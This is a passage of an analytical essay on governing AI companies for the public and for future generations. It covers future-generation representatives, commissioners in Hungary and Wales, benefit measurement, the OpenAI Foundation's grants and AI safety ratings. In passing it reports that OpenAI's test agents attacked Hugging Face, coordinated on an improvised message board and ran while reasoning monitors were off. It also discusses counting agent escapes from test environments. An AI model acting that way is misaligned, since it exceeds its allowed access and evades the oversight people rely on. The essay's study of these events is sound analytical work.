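Each group had ten minutes to choose one of two sums and agree how to divide it. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. If it took the smaller one, the next group had the same choice. Taking the larger sum therefore gained a group 900 yen and cost every later group 900 yen.

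In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Her pay still depended on what her own group chose, so she had no financial reason to represent later groups well.

| | Groups without a representative | Groups with one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 25 | 35 |
| Groups that took the smaller, sustainable sum | 7 (28%) | 21 (60%) |
| Ordinary members who ended up favouring it | 28% | 54% |
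| Average discussion | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

The representative added her own vote to the sustainable side, and the other two members were also much more likely to favour it when she was there. She made the most difference in groups where at least one member had scored as less generous on a questionnaire. Groups of three generous people took the sustainable sum about half the time with or without her. But of the 33 representatives whose final opinions the researchers could classify, only 23 favoured the option that was better for the people they represented.

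Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not fully independent. The researchers also noted that Japanese students might have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. Students could see the next "generation" in the waiting room, so they did not have to imagine people decades away. The sacrifice was also small, at about $3 each (900 yen split three ways), whereas a delay at an AI company could cost an investor millions.

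The researchers asked for replications in other societies. Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021) returned to the same dilemma in *Imaginary future generations*, but their team overlaps with the original one. Results from researchers who did not develop the method would be more persuasive. The original team has also worked with Japanese districts, where some residents plan as if they lived in the future and others plan as themselves. These exercises are more realistic but harder to evaluate, because nobody yet knows which plans future residents would prefer.

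Everyone in the laboratory knew that later groups needed 900 yen more, so the experiment doesn't test whether a representative can work out what future generations need. It is decent evidence that she can make people care more about the future. A director with this role at Anthropic might persuade colleagues to take a distant risk seriously, but she would still have to guess whether a particular delay would reduce it.

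### Commissioners in Hungary and Wales

Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007, after lobbying by the nonprofit Védegylet. Parliament elected the first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008, and by that December he had an office of about 40 people, according to the research project CONVERGE. His main task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. He could suspend administrative orders and ask the Constitutional Court to act. Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, described his powers as "strong and very specific".

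They did not last. In January 2012 a new law merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and made Fülöp a deputy. The Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, in *The Role of the Ombudsman*, attributes his resignation that year to the change. He left on 1 September, three days after giving notice, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *HUNGARY*.

The weaker office has still taken part in important cases. In 2018, partly to protect groundwater for future generations, the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy commissioner had opposed the law, but Hungary's president brought the case, so the court might have reached the same decision without the deputy.

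Wales gave its commissioner much less power from the start. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, the commissioner advises public bodies and can formally review how they work. A body must respond to the recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The power to review is the strongest the commissioner has, but the current commissioner, Derek Walker, called it "not a strong power". *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found that commissioners had used it only twice in ten years.

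The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, challenged the Welsh Government's plan for the M4 relief road, a motorway around Newport. Howe (2017), in *Summary Proof of Evidence*, told a public inquiry that the road was not in future generations' best interests and that £1 billion could do more for them if spent another way. Clark (2018), in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, reported that the government called her suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted".

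The inquiry's inspector sided with the government and found a "compelling case" for the road. But in June 2019 the new First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to build it. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) explains that he thought it unaffordable, at an estimated £1.57 billion in 2019 prices. He also said he would have rejected it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available, because the road would permanently damage protected wetlands.

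Howe got the result she wanted and called it a "brave decision". Her objections may have made it easier for Drakeford to overrule the inspector, but he could have reached the same decision based on the cost and the wetlands alone. His government had also declared a climate emergency a few weeks earlier. The decision did not settle what the Act required. Later that month, Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe was meeting officials to discuss "fundamental differences" in how they interpreted the Act.

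| Office | Strongest power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, from 2001 | Delay legislation | Closed after one term |
| Hungary, 2008–2011 | Suspend administrative orders and go to the Constitutional Court | Parliament reduced it to a deputy's post |
| Wales, since 2016 | Review public bodies and require a response | Still operating, with few formal reviews |

John and MacAskill conclude that offices with strong powers are currently too partisan to survive an election. Three offices are not much evidence for that. Hungary's parliament downgraded Fülöp's office after a new government came to power, while the Labour Party led the Welsh Government throughout the Act's first ten years. The Welsh office may have lasted because it was weak or because no hostile government took over.

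González-Ricoy suggests other reasons why these offices are fragile. Parliaments usually create them by ordinary laws, which the next parliament can repeal, and the future people they represent can't protest when an office closes. He reports a proposal to involve civil society groups in the offices' work, so that living people would defend them. Anthropic's trustees might gain similar protection by telling outside groups more about what they do.

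A government can weaken an office through its budget without changing the law. Welsh ministers fund the commissioner who is supposed to criticise them, and new accounting rules stop him from saving up for expensive reviews. The Senedd committee wants parliament to appoint and fund future commissioners, and wants them to be able to start legal challenges. The Institute of Welsh Affairs' *A Senedd that works for Future Generations* (2026) includes a separate proposal for a parliamentary Committee for the Future. Its members would have to win elections, but they could question ministers about long-term risks as part of their normal work.

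### What "long-term" adds to a company's charter

Anthropic's purpose is the "long-term benefit of humanity", so its directors can legitimately consider the interests of someone born in 2090. If they delayed a profitable model to protect her, they could point to the charter when stockholders complained. But the phrase doesn't specify how much weight to give her interests against those of people alive now.

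Suppose releasing a model now instead of in a year would save 100,000 lives by speeding up medical research, but a year of further testing would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Testing would save an average of 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, so an early release looks better. If the directors also count a trillion people who could live later, the average rises to about a million, and testing looks much better. John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber us by thousands or millions to one, so a trillion is low by their estimate.

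The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If testing reduced the risk by only one in 100 million, it would save about 10,000 lives on average, and early release would again save more lives. The calculation also counts people who are never born as deaths. A director who thinks never being born harms nobody would go back to the figure of 8,000. Both directors could say they were serving humanity's long-term benefit.

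An early release can also help future people. It might lead to better defences against pandemics or, as Anthropic's founders hope, keep a cautious company ahead of reckless ones. That reasoning could be right, but the company could use it to describe almost any release date as good for the future.

Even under OpenAI's stricter duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the directors would have to choose between a patient who needs a new drug this year and a person born in 2090, because both are part of humanity.

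The philosopher Anja Karnein, whom González-Ricoy quotes, warns that officials may find speaking for the future a "convenient and self-righteous way to avoid their duties to contemporaries". An AI company could defend polluting turbines or low pay for data workers by saying that faster progress will benefit billions of people in the future. Nobody can speak with authority for those future people, whereas the data workers and the people living near the turbines can dispute what the company says about them.

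González-Ricoy thinks a narrow mandate with close monitoring would leave less room for such abuse. For example, a company could promise not to release any model that gives substantial help to someone trying to start a pandemic, and let outsiders check its tests. That would protect people in 2090 without requiring anyone to guess their tastes or add up trillions of lives. But the rule would not cover dangers nobody foresaw when the company wrote it, which a trustee with more discretion might notice.

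### Letting AI systems speak for the future

An AI system could also take the role that the Kochi researchers gave students. Before each major release, it could read the safety tests and long-range forecasts and argue on behalf of people who will be alive in 2090. It would cost less than an assembly and could attend every meeting. It wouldn't need special authority to be useful, since the students had none and still changed their groups' decisions.

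But an AI system has no more access to future people's wishes than a trustee does. Fulay and colleagues propose training AI representatives on investors' stated preferences, and an investor could correct a model that misrepresented her. A model representing people in 2090 would have to rely mostly on what people have written up to now, so it might present today's opinions as theirs. It could also sound more certain than the forecasts justify.

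The company's control over the model is a further problem. If Anthropic asked Claude whether releasing the next Claude would be good for future generations, Anthropic would have both trained the model and written the question. Directors could put questions to models from several competing developers and publish the instructions and answers, so that outsiders could check for bias. Even if all the models' answers agreed, the models might have learned the same assumptions from largely the same text.

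## Why results for affected groups are hard to measure

Investors can judge directors by the share price, but a company's public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than its profits, as ABC News points out. An AI company's accounts don't show how its customers, workers and neighbours have fared. Effects on these groups should still be easier to find out than effects on future people, since a representative of people who will live in 2090 can never learn whether she helped them. Bebchuk and colleagues could read sale contracts to see what each group received, but most decisions at an AI company don't produce a document with that information.

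### What gets in the way

Benefit has no agreed unit. Suppose a model helps doctors diagnose 1,000 patients earlier, but 200 translators lose their jobs because of it. Someone has to decide how many early diagnoses make up for a lost job, and people's priorities differ. When Anthropic surveyed Americans, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while 64% feared that it would cause job losses. People could agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether it did good. Economists can convert some harms into money, as Qiang and colleagues did for the pollution from xAI's turbines. It is harder to put a monetary value on "cognitive dependency", people's reliance on AI to think for them, which 56% of those surveyed feared.

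Even with a unit of measurement, measuring a result requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, the difference would be 450 deaths, which nobody could detect in the total. The company could learn more by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. A company's structure cannot be tested this way, because there is only one OpenAI and nobody can observe how it would have behaved if its nonprofit had kept full control.

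Some effects appear only after a product has been withdrawn. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for less than two years. If a ten-year-old learned to write less well because she used it for homework, her teachers might notice soon, but the effect on her career would take decades to show. By then she would have used many other models, and the directors who approved GPT-4o would have left.

Effects can also be large in total but tiny for each person. If a chatbot made its users slightly too trusting, so that 10.1% of them fell for a scam each year instead of 10%, there would be 500,000 more victims among 500 million users. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need to compare roughly 1.4 million users with 1.4 million similar people who didn't use the chatbot, which is more people than any ordinary survey includes. The company might have enough users for the comparison, but the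 victims would have no reason to connect their losses with the company or with one another.

If a safety measure works, the harm it prevents never happens. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two delays its safety committee requested prevented an accident or only postponed a useful product. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. If attackers would have exploited 300 of them, fewer than 1% of the repairs prevented an attack. The other repairs may still have been sensible, because nobody knew in advance which flaws attackers would find.

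The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence. Suppose a company has released 20 models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk, p. The chance of 20 safe releases in a row is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 14%. The safe record therefore can't rule out a risk of one in ten per release, which would be intolerable for a danger that could kill millions of people.

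Finally, the companies hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders judge the risks but wouldn't show who had gained or lost. Sometimes the companies lack the data too. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but Not For Private Gain reports that they weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

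### Rewarding what is easy to count

Paying people for measurable results can backfire, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee who divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If her pay depends on a measurable task, she will do more of it and may neglect the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

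Suppose an AI company employs a safety researcher to run standard tests, which it can count, and to look for dangers nobody has thought of, which it can't. An extra hour of tests is worth B₁ to the company, and an extra hour of open-ended searching is worth B₂. Each extra hour she spends on tests reduces her searching by k hours. In a simple version of the model, where the employer can measure the tests exactly, the best bonus for an hour of tests is

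bonus = B₁ − k × B₂.

If tests are worth $100 an hour, searching is worth $160 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is $100 − 0.5 × $160, or $20. An employer who ignored the searching would pay $100 and get too many tests. If searching were worth $200 an hour, the best bonus would be zero. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the researcher will do some of both tasks without a bonus, perhaps because she finds the work interesting. Under that assumption, a flat salary can get better work out of her than a bonus.

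They also suggest giving measurable tasks to some people and unmeasurable tasks to others. This is another reason for a mission guardian without shares, since a share price measures expected profit fairly well and safety badly.

Holmström and Milgrom wrote about individual employees, but a public grade could affect a company in a similar way. If customers and politicians looked at how many safety documents a company published, its managers would have reason to move staff from research to writing. But leaving safety unmeasured is also a problem, because profit would then be the only result anyone could see.

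### $41 million from a $167 billion charity

The OpenAI Foundation's spending shows how a correct figure can mislead. In its tax filing for 2025, the Foundation reported about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, and holdings worth about $167 billion at the end of the year. The figures come from the New York Times, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The ratio is

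$41 million ÷ $167 billion ≈ 0.025%,

or about $1 in grants for every $4,000 of assets.

The figure does show that the Foundation gave away very little compared with what it owned at the end of the year, but it is a poor guide to a normal year. The Foundation got its present stake in a restructuring that took effect only in late October, so it held those shares for about nine weeks of 2025. It started the year with about $14 million in cash and gave away almost three times that amount. Most of its wealth was stock in a company that had not yet listed, along with $26.8 billion in rights to more stock, and a clinic could not use either to pay nurses.

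Giving has since increased. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million of it. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the $167 billion the Foundation held at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain still considers the pace slow and compares it with the 5% a year that American private foundations have to spend, which would be about $8.4 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but the comparison is a fair measure of how quickly a rich charity could give. Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, which makes waiting harder to justify.

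Neither percentage measures benefit. If OpenAI's value had doubled on 31 December, the ratio for 2025 would have fallen to about 0.012%, although every recipient would have had the same money. A grant of $1 million for a successful vaccine trial also counts the same as $1 million for a training course that nobody finishes. Grant totals also leave out other actions, such as stopping a dangerous model, which might be the most valuable thing the Foundation does in a year.

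Anthropic's promises have the same limitation. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company is committing 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the offer price of $83, the initial shares were worth about $70 billion. Anthropic hasn't yet decided what most of the money is for, though it mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular populations as possibilities.

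### How far ratings disagree

Specialist agencies sell investors ratings of how well ordinary companies treat people and the environment. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) compared six of these agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. On a scale where 0 means two agencies' scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the correlation between the two largest agencies was 0.92.

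Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon then worked out why the agencies disagreed. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories so that they could compare similar indicators.

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies use different indicators for the same subject | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies cover different subjects | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies consider different subjects more important | 6% |

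One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave each year, and another by how many sue it. A company whose workers are too frightened to sue would do well on the lawsuit measure. Agencies that liked a company overall also tended to score it well on individual subjects, which suggests that their general impressions influenced those scores.

Differences in weights account for little of the disagreement among the ratings. Nurses, investors and residents of Memphis could easily remove that part by each applying their own weights, but the ratings would still disagree. For them to agree, someone would first have to settle how to measure each subject.

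Two critiques of OpenAI illustrate this problem because their verdicts, read alone, seem to conflict over whether its mission changed. *Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI as compliant with its promise to leave its mission unchanged. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for removing explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Both could be right if one refers to the formal mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity and the other to the longer wording that OpenAI used elsewhere.

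### What the grades for AI companies record

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford University, scores what developers disclose on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero on the indicator for how it acquires training data, although OpenAI had named some broad sources, including public information and material from its users. The index measures disclosure rather than outcomes, so a company could earn points by openly describing a harmful practice. It is still useful because outsiders need data to study effects on people, and companies were especially secretive about their models' impact after release.

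The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more weight to policies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, published it in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the companies, including xAI, didn't answer the institute's survey. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control.

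Nine of the index's 37 indicators concern current harms, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Axios reported the July edition's grades on 7 July, the same day OpenAI restarted the tests in which its agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board since May. OpenAI ranked second, and its score had hardly moved from the 2.31 in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The reviewers couldn't have known about events that OpenAI had not understood. This is a reason to read the grades as a judgement of a company's stated precautions, not of whether those precautions work.

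Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tests models directly. The firm measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether it keeps refusing when someone tries to trick it. The scores are closer to a measure of outcomes than a company's policies are, because a company can't raise its score just by writing a better document. But they show how a model behaves in a test, not how its behavior affects people. A refusal protects a hospital only if an attacker can't get the same help from another model. The index also doesn't cover jobs, pollution or the treatment of data workers.

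Campaigners have focused on whether OpenAI kept its promises to the attorneys general. *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics who had written to California's attorney general in May 2026, concludes that the company met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It also reports that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over about two years, and that Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. This record of conduct is better evidence than a written policy, but it does not establish harm, since OpenAI could have moved a dissolved team's work elsewhere, and a contract with a company Altman partly owns could be a good one.

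Not For Private Gain finds OpenAI compliant with five of its 20 commitments and presumes compliance with another eight, mainly because nothing public suggests a breach. Only one of the 20, on reducing risks to teenagers and others, is directly about how users fare, and the coalition rates OpenAI partially compliant with it. The coalition also lists eight subjects that OpenAI's first annual mission report should cover, all about governance, including what the safety committee did and what resources it had. That focus is understandable for lawyers enforcing an agreement, but OpenAI could cover all eight subjects fully without showing that anyone was better off.

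Companies choose the evidence in their own benefit reports. Anthropic plans to publish one every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. The company measures itself against five goals, including "AI's benefits are shared by everyone", and the trustees add a closing comment. Although the goals are outcomes, much of the evidence in the report's foreword is about activity. For example, the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. This saves time, but the number of patients it helped depends on whether doctors and supplies reached them sooner.

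Another of Anthropic's examples comes closer to measuring a benefit. In Burkina Faso, staff of the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. If the number of attended births rises after the team investigates, and rises faster than at similar clinics without the dashboards, Anthropic will have good evidence that Claude helped.

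Comparing companies with different structures could show whether structure makes a difference, which most of these grades don't measure. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque is a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, published her study in November. She assesses both the companies' structures and their actions, and concludes that all three end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest.

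Lévesque's explanation is plausible, because all three companies need enormous sums for computing. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. But comparing three companies can't isolate the effect of structure, since they also differ in age, wealth and leadership. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also looks like an exception to this explanation, unless the company expected its reputation to be worth more than the contract. Lévesque's study records what companies did, so even a clear difference between them wouldn't show how much their customers or neighbours gained.

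### What auditors will and won't check

Outside auditors could fill some of these gaps. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft is not among them. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors must check.

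An internal control is a procedure a company uses to catch its own mistakes, such as requiring two people to approve a release. An auditor could usefully check whether the procedure exists and whether staff follow it. For example, an auditor who examined OpenAI's logs in June 2026 might have noticed that the monitors weren't running on its cybersecurity tests, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

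The same auditor could find every control in order while a data worker in Nairobi earned too little to live on and a child in Memphis developed asthma. The commitments, as described so far, do not require auditors to find out how either person is doing or to judge whether releasing a model was good for humanity. Financial auditors have a similarly limited role. They confirm that a company's accounts are accurate and leave investors to decide whether the business is any good.

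OpenAI has invited four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the goals people intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on publishing results and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors may learn far more about dangerous models than an ordinary auditor would, but they too will study the technology, not the people it affects.

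### One outcome for each group

Each of the five groups has at least one result that could be measured. The suggestions below are narrow because a narrow figure with a fair comparison is more informative than a broad score without one.

| Group | Outcome | Comparison | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Share of users who lost money or needed medical care after following a model's advice | Random users who received a new safeguard later | Harm that users don't connect with the advice |
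| Workers | Hourly take-home pay of the lowest-paid tenth, including contractors' staff | Similar jobs in the same cities | Distress, and fear of speaking up |
| Host communities | Emergency visits for asthma per 10,000 residents | Similar neighbourhoods without a data centre, before and after it opens | Illness far from the site |
| Mission beneficiaries | Deaths from a particular disease where a company or its charity funds an AI health programme | Districts that a lottery assigns to join a year later | Everything else the company does |
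| Future generations | Times AI agents escaped their test environment, per million hours of operation | The same company in earlier years, and its competitors | Dangers that don't begin with an escape |

The measure for future generations is the weakest because it uses small escapes today as a proxy for a disaster that may never happen, and small escapes might not predict large ones. A company with poor monitoring would also find fewer escapes and look safer than a careful competitor.

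Outside testers could partly correct for poor monitoring by secretly staging harmless escapes. Suppose they staged 50 in a year and the company noticed 40, or 80%. If the company reported eight real escapes, the best estimate of the true number would be 8 ÷ 0.8, or ten. That estimate would be too low if real escapes were harder to notice than staged ones, as they probably would be if the agents were trying to hide. The tests would still give the company a reason to look harder, since noticing more of the staged escapes would improve its record.

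People outside the companies should collect some of these figures. Health departments already have records of asthma visits, and researchers could interview data workers without going through their employers. Only the company can divide its users at random, so it would have to let outsiders design the experiment and publish the result even if it is bad. Holmström and Milgrom's work is a reason to be cautious about tying bonuses to any of the figures. A manager whose bonus depended on the average pay of the lowest-paid tenth could replace those workers with software, which would raise the average for those who remained.
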